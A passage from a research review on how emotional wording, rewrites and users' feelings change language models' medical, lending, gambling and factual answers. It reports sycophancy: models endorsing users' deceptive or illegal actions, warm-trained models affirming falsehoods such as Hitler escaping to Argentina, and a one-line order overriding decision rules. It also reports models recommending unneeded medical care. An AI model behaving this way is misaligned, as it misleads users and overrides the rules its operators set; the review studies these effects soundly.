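| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.5 | −10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.6 | −14.9 |

The physicians appear steady mostly because the selection keeps only cases where their majority answer did not change. Before this selection, the majority answer changed in 9.4% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the question and the tone. These rates are substantial, although different physicians would sometimes disagree about an identical message too. The models' losses are more informative because the cases were not chosen to help or hurt the models.

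It is less clear that tone caused the losses. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost slightly more when only the patient's gender changed. The experiment has no control in which GPT-4o rewrites a message without altering its tone or gender. The two right-hand columns also cover different sets of cases, because the gender changes apply to exam-style questions as well. In a fairer comparison, using the patients' messages alone and before any selection, removing the gender words lowered GPT-4o's score by about 8.5 points, as much as the uncertain tone did and almost as much as the colourful tone did. Much of the apparent sensitivity to tone may therefore be sensitivity to any rewording.

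### Recommending too much care

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, even on the original messages, and rewording the messages often made this worse. One patient had stomach pain and thought a spicy lunch might have caused it. None of the five models recommended tests for the original message, but all five did when it was reworded to sound unsure. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version.

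Hedging could also have the opposite effect. In one case, a cancer patient had had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week, and the physicians recommended a visit and tests. When the patient's message was reworded to mention "some difficulty" and ask whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment, four of the five models recommended neither a visit nor tests. The new wording plays down the symptom and suggests a harmless cause, so the models may have responded to its content as much as to its tone.

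Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers train general models to be helpful and test medical ones on factual questions, and that neither practice teaches a model to weigh the downsides of extra care. They also acknowledge that real patients may write differently from the model that changed the messages' tone, that two messages can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent, and that the benchmark doesn't measure what happens when a doctor reads a model's recommendation and can overrule it.

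### Hardship stories and written rules

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases, three each about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one, a homeowner wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680 and debt payments of no more than 40% of income. The applicant's debt payments are low enough and the income is verified, but the credit score is 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The models saw three kinds of prompt:

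- The emotional version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, so the model should refuse.
- The neutral control adds a passage of about the same length about a botanical garden. The model should refuse again.
- The evidence version raises the score to 700, and the model should approve.

The evidence version is needed because a model that refused everyone would pass the first two tests. Chun and Elkins also wrote the added passages at three levels of intensity and in two styles, fluent and broken. Each model answered every version 20 times.

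The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B. Across all eight, the hardship stories shifted the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to +1.4). Mistral-7B was the only model whose interval excluded zero, with a shift of −2.6 points. It also failed to return a usable answer more often in one version than in the other, which could account for the shift. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest.

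The flip rate was also low, at 2.9%. Of the 194 flips, 88 were towards approval and 106 were away from it. Chun and Elkins did not repeat identical prompts to measure how often decisions flip by chance, though this matters less with so few flips.

The models made similar decisions even though the passages contrasted clearly. One of the published emotional passages contains a plea for an exception, while its neutral counterpart contains a request to apply the rules strictly, so the two differ in what is requested as well as in feeling.

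The result is less convincing for the grade appeals. When the decisive evidence changed, the models changed their decision correctly in 82.2% of trials overall, and almost always in the financial and medical cases, but in only 44% and 55% of trials in two of the academic cases. If a model misses evidence that should settle a case, its failure to respond to a sad story isn't strong evidence of good judgment.

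Chun and Elkins also describe the models as roughly 100 times less susceptible than people. They compare effects using Cohen's $h$, a measure of the distance between two proportions. If $p_A$ is the approval rate with the emotional story and $p_N$ the rate with the neutral passage, then

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_N}.$$

The models' $h$ was 0.003 in absolute value, while Chun and Elkins put the human range at 0.3 to 0.8. If a third of applicants normally succeed, an $h$ of 0.3 means about 15 more approvals per hundred. But the human figures come from other experiments, such as studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. No person decided these nine cases, and people might do just as well on simple comparisons such as whether 672 is less than 680.

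### Removing the instructions to ignore the story

In the main experiment, Chun and Elkins labelled the story as inadmissible, told the model to ignore it, and gave it rules that excluded personal narratives. In further tests, they removed some of these safeguards. The table shows the shift in approval rate in percentage points.

| Version | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
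| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts, no rule excluding it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be persuasive | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Three borderline cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

Every interval includes zero except those for the immigration cases. But the intervals for the harder versions are wide enough to include shifts of four to seven points, more than the three points Chun and Elkins treat as negligible. They also describe no version that removes the instruction, the exclusion rule and the separate placement at once. The paper is inconsistent about which models were tested without the instruction, since its main text reports results for all eight but an appendix mentions only three open ones.

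The persuasive stories have a reported flip rate of 43.2%, despite a shift of only 0.6 points. About a third of decisions in the main cases were approvals, and at that rate about 45% of randomly paired answers would disagree. The high flip rate may therefore come from how the analysis paired the answers, but Chun and Elkins do not explain it.

Other tests rule out simpler explanations. Unusual cut-offs, such as a credit score of 723, gave the same result, so the models weren't just recalling familiar ones. Their decisions could also be changed. A one-line order to approve regardless of the rules raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it almost completely.

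Almost all of the small immigration effect comes from Llama-3-8B, which shifted by 6.1 points. Six of the other models did not shift at all. In a case about the one-year deadline for claiming asylum, accounts of torture and persecution had no effect on any model. Chun and Elkins left out rules with waivers or exceptions that a hardship story could help an applicant qualify for. That is a sensible way to isolate incidental emotion, but the story counts as evidence when a real claim depends on such an exception.

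The study's main weakness is that its nine core cases leave little to judge once a model has found the right number or document. The three borderline cases were meant to fix this. In one, a student has finished 40% of an assignment and the rule requires "substantial progress". The hardship story raised approvals by 8.2 points (95% interval: −1.5 to +17.9), with increases of 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Those two figures are each based on only about 20 answers per version, and this was the largest shift among many comparisons, so Chun and Elkins treat it as a hypothesis to test. The models also gave differing answers about a patient with borderline vital signs and intermittent confusion, but the story had no clear effect in that case.

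### Why the results disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B, so the choice of models explains only part of their disagreement. Hardship stories shifted its approval rate by 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero, while changes of tone lowered its triage accuracy by 4.9 points, even where the physicians' majority judgment did not change. Differences in emotional intensity would predict the opposite pattern, since a few intensifiers had more effect than pleas from people in despair.

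A better explanation is that GPT-4o rewrote the patients' messages, whereas Chun and Elkins added a passage without changing the facts. Rewriting a symptom can slightly change its meaning, but adding text next to a credit score of 672 doesn't change the number. Similarly, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit disputes, retelling the whole story in the third person flipped far more moral verdicts than adding a sentence to it. The losses after gender changes in the triage study also fit this explanation.

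Rewording can't be the full explanation, though, because added emotion does have an effect when there is no rule to apply. In one scenario from *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, the owner of a small online shop has made a profit in only one month, of about $370, and wants to quit a job and borrow money to expand. Across this and two similar plans, adding distress raised GPT-5.5's endorsement from 8.0 to 21.2 on a 100-point scale and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25.0 to 47.6, but it did not raise Claude Opus 4.8's. These models are newer than those in the other two studies, so the effect is not confined to old or small models. However, the user also presses for agreement, so sycophancy may explain some of the increase.

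A loan example in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows how a decision can change when a model weighs several factors against each other. The applicant, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584, asks for $3,064. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English, reasoning that the loan was small and the job stable. It rejected a version with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, reasoning that the score was too low. The example concerns the quality of the writing, not emotion, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Both lines of reasoning sound acceptable, but a firm credit score threshold would have ruled one of them out.

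Separating the story from the facts seems to matter less. In Chun and Elkins's tests, mixing the story in with the facts changed the shift by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The steadiness Chun and Elkins found is therefore most likely due to explicit rules and unaltered facts, but the two studies differ in both respects. Adding an emotional passage to the triage messages without rewriting them, with and without written criteria, would help to separate their effects. In practice, a lender that only needs to compare a score with 680 can use a line of ordinary code. There is more reason to use a language model for cases that call for judgment, but the evidence of steadiness in those cases is much weaker.

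### Risk-taking under emotional prompts

Experiments on gambling give the model itself an emotion to act out. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers. They offered it choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. If $S$ is the sure amount, $G$ the prize and $p$ the chance of winning, the gamble is worth

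$$\Delta EV = pG - S$$

more than the sure amount on average. In this example the difference is $5, so a player who wants the highest average winnings should gamble. Tak and colleagues varied the amounts and fitted a curve to the model's choices,

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value, and $b$ is a general leaning towards or away from gambling.

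Without an assigned emotion, the model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more. When the prompt assigned it fear, it almost never gambled anywhere in the range tested. When the prompt assigned it anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Fear and anger shift people's choices in the same directions, but the effects on the model were often far more extreme. Even mild fear in the prompt stopped it gambling completely, and with fear assigned, it rejected every gamble that could also lose money.

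Not every emotion affected the model the way it affects people. Research suggests that sadness makes people less averse to bets with unknown odds, but a sad prompt made the model slightly more averse to them.

This is weak evidence about users who are actually frightened, because the prompts told the model to simulate a feeling. In the paper's example of the resulting reasoning, a model works out that the gamble is better, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. That is closer to following an instruction than to being swayed by a mood. It also helps explain the contrast with Chun and Elkins, who found that DeepSeek R1, in its written reasoning, mentioned the hardship story every time and rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. In both experiments the model did roughly what the prompt asked. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought neutral choices closer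 to the highest average winnings but also made the model more responsive to assigned emotions.

The effects look smaller when the emotion comes once, before a long series of choices. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw repeatedly from decks of cards and must learn which decks lose money over time. Induced emotion did not significantly change the models' long-run results on average, although it does change people's. But anger made the models less sensitive to penalties, and in some settings they explored less at the start and settled on a strategy sooner.

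## Factual answers and personal advice to users who express feelings

Upset users usually mention their feelings to a chatbot and then ask a question, rather than asking it to act out those feelings as in the gambling prompts. Mentioning a feeling makes little difference to how most tested models answer factual questions. It matters more when a developer has trained the model to sound warm, and it can matter a good deal when the user wants advice.

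### One emotional sentence before a question

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write an emotional sentence of five to eight words for each test question. The fearful sentence placed before a question about saving for a vacation was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The question and answer options stayed the same, and the models ran at a setting that removes most random variation. The six question sets covered school mathematics, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense, general reasoning and social situations.

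On school mathematics questions, the emotional sentence changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B by less than half a point for all six emotions. The accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell by up to 1.8 points. Results varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Those questions ask about people's motives and reactions, so a model may treat the user's emotion as part of the situation described.

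On the medical questions, stronger wording such as "I am extremely angry" did not consistently lower accuracy more than "I am angry". Sentences that four graduate students wrote without AI help led to about the same accuracy as those GPT-4o wrote, although this check used only Qwen3-14B and 219 questions. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of a mathematics problem also made little difference.

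These averages could hide gains and losses that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by training a small program to choose an emotion for each question. It did at least as well as the average emotional sentence on the five question sets they tried, and they conclude that emotion carries a weak signal that developers could use. But they did not test whether a program choosing among six neutral sentences would produce the same gain. If it did, the benefit would come from having a choice of wordings rather than from emotion.

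### Emotional rewrites of a whole question

Accuracy falls more when emotion runs through the whole question. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to rewrite 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotions while keeping every number and relationship. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours at 18 miles per hour. In the disgusted version, he drives "a disgusting 5 hours" and then slobbers his way back. Qwen-2.5-3B, a very small model, correctly placed him 54 miles from home in the original but answered 234 in the disgusted version, which is the total distance he drove.

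Dokme and colleagues tested eighteen models. They also had the rewriting model turn each emotional version back into neutral language without seeing the original. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when the models were not told to reason step by step.

| Question set | Models | Original | Emotional | Made neutral again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12 open | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
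| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6 frontier | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Simpler arithmetic (MultiArith) | 12 open | 86.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Simpler arithmetic (MultiArith) | 6 frontier | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 12 open | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 6 frontier | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 |

The frontier group ranges from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. Across all the models, disgust lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points, fear by 5.2, and joy by only 1.9.

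Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on school mathematics, so a difference between models can't explain why their results differ. An added sentence changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point, while an emotional rewrite lowered it by 3.1 points. Zhao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own data, where paraphrasing the mathematics problems in an emotional style lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Rewriting also had more effect than adding text in the experiments on triage and loans.

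It is harder to tell whether accuracy falls because of the feeling or because of the rewriting, but Dokme and colleagues make a good case for the feeling. Neutral paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by only about one point, in no consistent direction, and neither bureaucratic nor archaic rewrites lowered it. However, rewrites with revolting details but no emotion words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so vivid material seems to distract models even when nobody expresses a feeling.

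Neutralizing the emotional problems restored most of the score the open models had lost, as expected if emotion alone caused the loss. But the frontier models recovered only 0.8 of the 2.3 points they had lost on school mathematics, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.8% on both the emotional and the neutralized problems. Some of the loss may come from small changes of meaning that remained in both rewrites. Dokme and colleagues also chose, from several acceptable rewrites of each problem, the one that differed most from the original, which probably made the effect larger. They say GPT-5.4's loss is close to the level of noise.

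Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the mistakes of four small models into types. In 30% of the failures on emotional versions, the model was distracted from a key detail, such as the return leg of a trip, compared with 14% to 17% of failures on neutral rewrites. Most of the failures on emotional versions were of kinds that neutral rewriting also produces.

### Rude and fearful prompts

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that rude prompts improved ChatGPT-4o's accuracy. The model answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference amounts to two questions.

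Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, running 1,446 questions ten times each on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The rude prompts began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was lower with the rude prompt in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved one, and higher in 5. The differences were small, though. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, counting those between polite and neutral prompts, and chance alone would produce about three. The clearest difference was in Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on humanities questions, which was 1.9 points lower with rude prompts than with neutral ones (95% confidence interval: 0.7 to 3.1).

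An average can also exaggerate the effect of tone. In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi gave five small open models joyful, angry, fearful and flat versions of the same language tasks. The average score was 58.1% on the joyful versions, 56.4% on the flat ones and 53.6% on the fearful ones. About 70% of the gap between flat and fearful comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose score fell from 72.2% to 21.2% on one task and from 19.2% to zero on another. A program scored these two tasks by searching for particular words, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the ability to answer.

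Some prompts that researchers describe as emotional also state an opinion. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, asked GPT-4 whether coffee improves concentration. The "negative" version of the question called the idea dubious and invited GPT-4 to agree, so any difference in the answers could be a response to the opinion rather than the tone. Testing the effect of tone requires varying feelings and opinions separately. The results are also harder to interpret because GPT-4 rated its own answers.

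### Models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did vary them separately, and also changed the model's own tone, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer, with more empathy and reassurance but the same content. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the warm replies: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

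The original and warm models answered 500 questions on each of general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. They gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points.

One question was whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. The warm version of Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and that declassified American documents support the idea.

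The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The problem was therefore not simply a general loss of ability, and a developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed it. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

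Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. In human writing, warmth often goes with softened truths and white lies, so a model trained to sound warm may also learn to soften the truth. Or people who rate chatbot answers may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and fine-tuning may then have strengthened what the model had learned from those ratings. A third possibility is that GPT-4o softened some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, which would catch frequent changes but could miss occasional ones.

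They then added short personal statements to the questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user was sad ("Nothing seems to be going right") and shrank to 5.24 when the user admired the model's knowledge. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London. The warm models then made about 11 points more errors than the originals. When the user also expressed a feeling, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 on plain questions. (The 6.8 is a simple average, while the 7.43 comes from a statistical model of the same comparison.)

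### What the original models did with sad users

Comparing warm models with the original ones shows the effect of warmth training, but not how an ordinary model treats a sad user, which is more relevant to most people. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes this in its detailed results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across the four question sets when the user didn't state an opinion.

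| Model | Original, plain question | Original, sad user | Warm, plain question | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama-70B | 78.5 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0 | 81.7 | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 90.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 |

Users' sadness barely affected the original models' accuracy on factual questions, changing it by between +0.35 and −1.32 points. Zhao and colleagues found similarly small changes with newer models. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered the original models' accuracy much more, by 2.4 to 7.4 points. Adding sadness to the wrong suggestion lowered it by at most another 2.1 points.

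Sadness affected the warm models less uniformly than the average of 11.9 points suggests. It widened the gap sharply for both Llama models and Qwen-32B but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, whose warm versions were slightly more accurate with sad users than with plain questions. The average is a fair summary of these five models but a poor guide to how other models would behave.

### Why the abstract gives a larger figure

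The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's increase exceeded 10 points. The larger increases come mainly from conditions in which the user also expressed a feeling, mentioned high stakes or suggested a wrong answer.

The earlier version lists eighteen such conditions for each model, and the increase was at least 10 points in about a third of them. Nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest increase was 27.5 points, when a sad user suggested a wrong answer to Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increases were mostly between 2 and 8 points. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases, and about 7 points is a better figure for an ordinary question.

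### Cold training and warm instructions

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were brief, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above across the test conditions. Llama-70B improved from about 78% to 85% correct on plain questions, while the other two changed little.

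This is strong evidence that fine-tuning alone does not cause the extra errors. It is weaker evidence that warmth itself does, because the cold replies were also more direct and more focused on information. Llama-70B's improvement may have come from that directness. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

Many companies set a chatbot's manner with instructions instead of further training. When the researchers instructed the same three models to be warm, the effects were smaller and less consistent. In the earlier version, warm instructions raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.4 points on plain questions but lowered it by 3.7 when a sad user suggested a wrong answer. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell in both cases, by 4.1 and 10.3 points.

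These instructions called for very strong warmth, as if from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Most commercial assistants are more moderately friendly, and their developers may also train them to stay accurate while being kind. Ibrahim and colleagues say that such training might avoid the trade-off, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. But small companies that build companion chatbots may well use fine-tuning as simple as the study's.

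### Agreement in deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

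Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the update as a sign that changes to a chatbot's personality already cause such problems in deployed products. The episode fits their results, but OpenAI did not train the update on warm rewrites, and nobody compared the model's answers to upset and calm users who asked the same question.

A model can also agree too much without any unusual update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and people responded when users described something they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. This figure is relative, so if people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60.

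The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave a bag of trash hanging on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that the lack of cans means visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided trash cans.

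Popular answers on Reddit are not always right, and strangers there may be harsher than a good adviser. But even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did, so the result doesn't depend on one badly trained model.

Cheng and colleagues compared how often models and people agree with users, but they did not compare distressed messages with calm ones. Many people who write about a quarrel are upset, yet the endorsement rate could be just as high for users who express no feeling.

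The evidence that distress itself changes advice comes from the experiments on premature plans, in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed the plans more when users were distressed, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. In the warmth study, sadness hardly changed the original models' factual accuracy. Together, these results suggest that distress affects models' advice more than their factual accuracy. However, no experiment here tested both on the same models, and the distressed users in the advice experiments also pressed for agreement.

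A model can be more lenient than people overall and still become a little less lenient when a user sounds self-righteous. Models' tendency to agree with users is therefore compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that, in Reddit disputes, models blamed narrators slightly more often when the narrators defended themselves.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also varied how sycophantic the AI was in three experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair the relationship.

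An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a possible reason. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. A reply that does neither doesn't help the reader see what the other person might want from an apology. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

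The harm was not limited to people who were already vulnerable or who knew little about technology. If developers designed safeguards only for users in obvious distress, they would therefore miss most of the people whom sycophantic advice affects.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether advice has helped them. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

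## Experiments on earlier turns of a conversation

Someone might tell a chatbot about a bitter divorce for half an hour and then ask whether a colleague's email was rude. To test whether the earlier conversation affects the answer, a researcher keeps the email question fixed and changes the conversation before it. The emotion is unrelated to the email, so the answer should stay the same.

Earlier turns are harder to control than a single added sentence. An angry account of a dispute with a landlord is often longer than a calm one, and it usually contains extra facts (he ignored three letters), opinions (he is obviously in the wrong) and instructions (just give me a straight answer). The model's own replies also become part of its input. After a reply like "You have every right to be upset", siding with the tenant is a natural continuation. Researchers can control these replies by writing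 both sides of the earlier conversation in advance, but they may then include replies the model would never have produced. If the model replies live, the angry and calm conversations soon differ in content as well as tone.

Dividing a text into turns can itself change a model's answer. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. Some of the smaller models gave visibly different estimates when the flips arrived one message at a time instead of all at once, even though the messages had no emotional content. Experiments on emotional tone therefore need a neutral conversation of the same length as the control, not a single question.

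In a pilot study, *Contextual Effects of Emotionally Valenced Feedback Prompts on LLM Response Style*, Skierkowska, Kurowski and colleagues (2026) asked three models everyday questions in Polish, then praised or criticised the models and compared their answers before and after. Some of the criticism was also an instruction, such as "Check the facts before answering!" GPT-4o mini's answers became 39 words shorter on average after praise and 29 words shorter after criticism. Phi-4's answers also became shorter after both, while Mistral Small's became longer after both. Since each model's answers changed in the same direction after either kind of feedback, much of the change may come from having another turn. The study had no neutral message to test this, and it measured the style of the answers, not the models' verdicts.

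Few experiments end with a question as unrelated to the earlier conversation as the one about the email. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) inserted everyday requests, such as one for a recipe, into therapy-style sessions with models. But it scored whether the models completed the task and whether themes from the session reappeared, so it provides little evidence about their judgment.

### Distressing text and "state anxiety"

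In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at that moment. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. In people, a score up to 37 counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more as high anxiety.

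GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average with no other text in the prompt. The researchers then put a first-person account of about 300 words describing a traumatic experience before each statement. The average rose to 67.8, with scores ranging from 61.6 after the account of a car accident to 77.2 after the account of a military trauma.

Next they added a calming exercise after the traumatic account, and the average fell to 44.4 (45.3 when calculated from the individual scores in the paper). An exercise GPT had written for chatbots worked best, with an average of 35.6. The exercises lowered the score much less after the military account, leaving it at 61.6.

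Ben-Zion and colleagues used neutral controls of the same length. A text about two-chamber legislatures led to lower scores than any of the traumatic accounts, so length alone can't explain the rise. When a 300-word passage from a vacuum cleaner manual replaced the calming exercise after a traumatic account, the scores barely fell, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't fade quickly. But the researchers didn't test longer gaps or real conversations, and the University of Zurich listed longer conversations among the open questions when it announced the results.

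The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the score. GPT-4 may simply have answered as the narrator. The prompt asked about the model's current state, but it also contained a first-person account of an event such as an ambush, followed almost immediately by "I am tense". Strong agreement is a likely continuation of that text, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed in any other way.

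### Whether the score predicts decisions

Ben-Zion and colleagues did not measure decisions, and they tested only one model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. They suggest that later work study tasks such as medical decisions.

An earlier paper, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), gave twelve models an anxiety questionnaire and also used a benchmark of social bias. According to Ben-Zion and colleagues, six of the twelve answered the questionnaire consistently, and all six scored higher after anxiety-inducing text than after neutral text. They also cite this line of work as evidence that such text worsens bias. But a text can change both a model's score and its decisions without the score predicting the decisions. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that the models or texts with the largest rises in score also have the largest changes in decisions.

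The closest thing to such a test gives little support for using the score. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, six small open models each wrote a scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, then rated how pleasant and how intense the feeling was. All six rated anger far from neutral. Four of them then played 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task with the scene in the prompt, but on average the scene did not significantly change their choices.

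Where anger had an effect, the ratings did not predict its direction. In the simplest of the three game set-ups, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier with an angry scene, while GPT-OSS-20B settled later, even though the two models had rated anger about equally far from neutral. With only 18 runs in each setting, the experiment could have missed modest effects. The neutral players had no scene, so there was no control for the added text. The scene stayed in the prompt throughout the game, so the lack of a long-term effect isn't due to the emotional text dropping out. Feedback from the cards may have outweighed the scene.

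Outside mood experiments, models also describe themselves in ways that don't match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares questionnaire scores with behaviour on everyday tasks, such as explaining the internet to a ten-year-old. Developers who want to know whether distressing text changes a model's decisions therefore have to test those decisions rather than rely on self-reports. Asking a model about its feelings can also change what it does next, as it did in Liu and colleagues' punishment game, so researchers should collect ratings and decisions in separate conversations.

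### Praise, anger and blame

Users often react to a first draft before asking for a better one. *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 131 Americans who supervise others at work. Each used GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked twice for improvements. The researchers told some participants to praise the model and say it could be proud, others to express anger, others to blame it and say it should be ashamed, and the rest to stay neutral.

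Four raters scored how much the statement improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially). The averages were 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with blame and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Praise and anger scored significantly higher than neutral, but blame did not. Since praise and anger both helped, the result doesn't suggest that kindness in particular makes the model work better. The participants wrote their own messages, so they may have given the model more information or pressed harder for changes when they wrote emotionally. The effect remained after adjusting for message length, but length is only a rough measure of what participants asked for.

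The raters were not told which group each participant was in, but they apparently also checked whether participants had expressed the assigned emotion, so they could probably work it out.

In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers, even if the warning might bankrupt it and eliminate 200 jobs. After a standard first question, they again had two turns to express the emotion. GPT-4o itself then scored how strongly each answer stressed the public interest and the company's interest.

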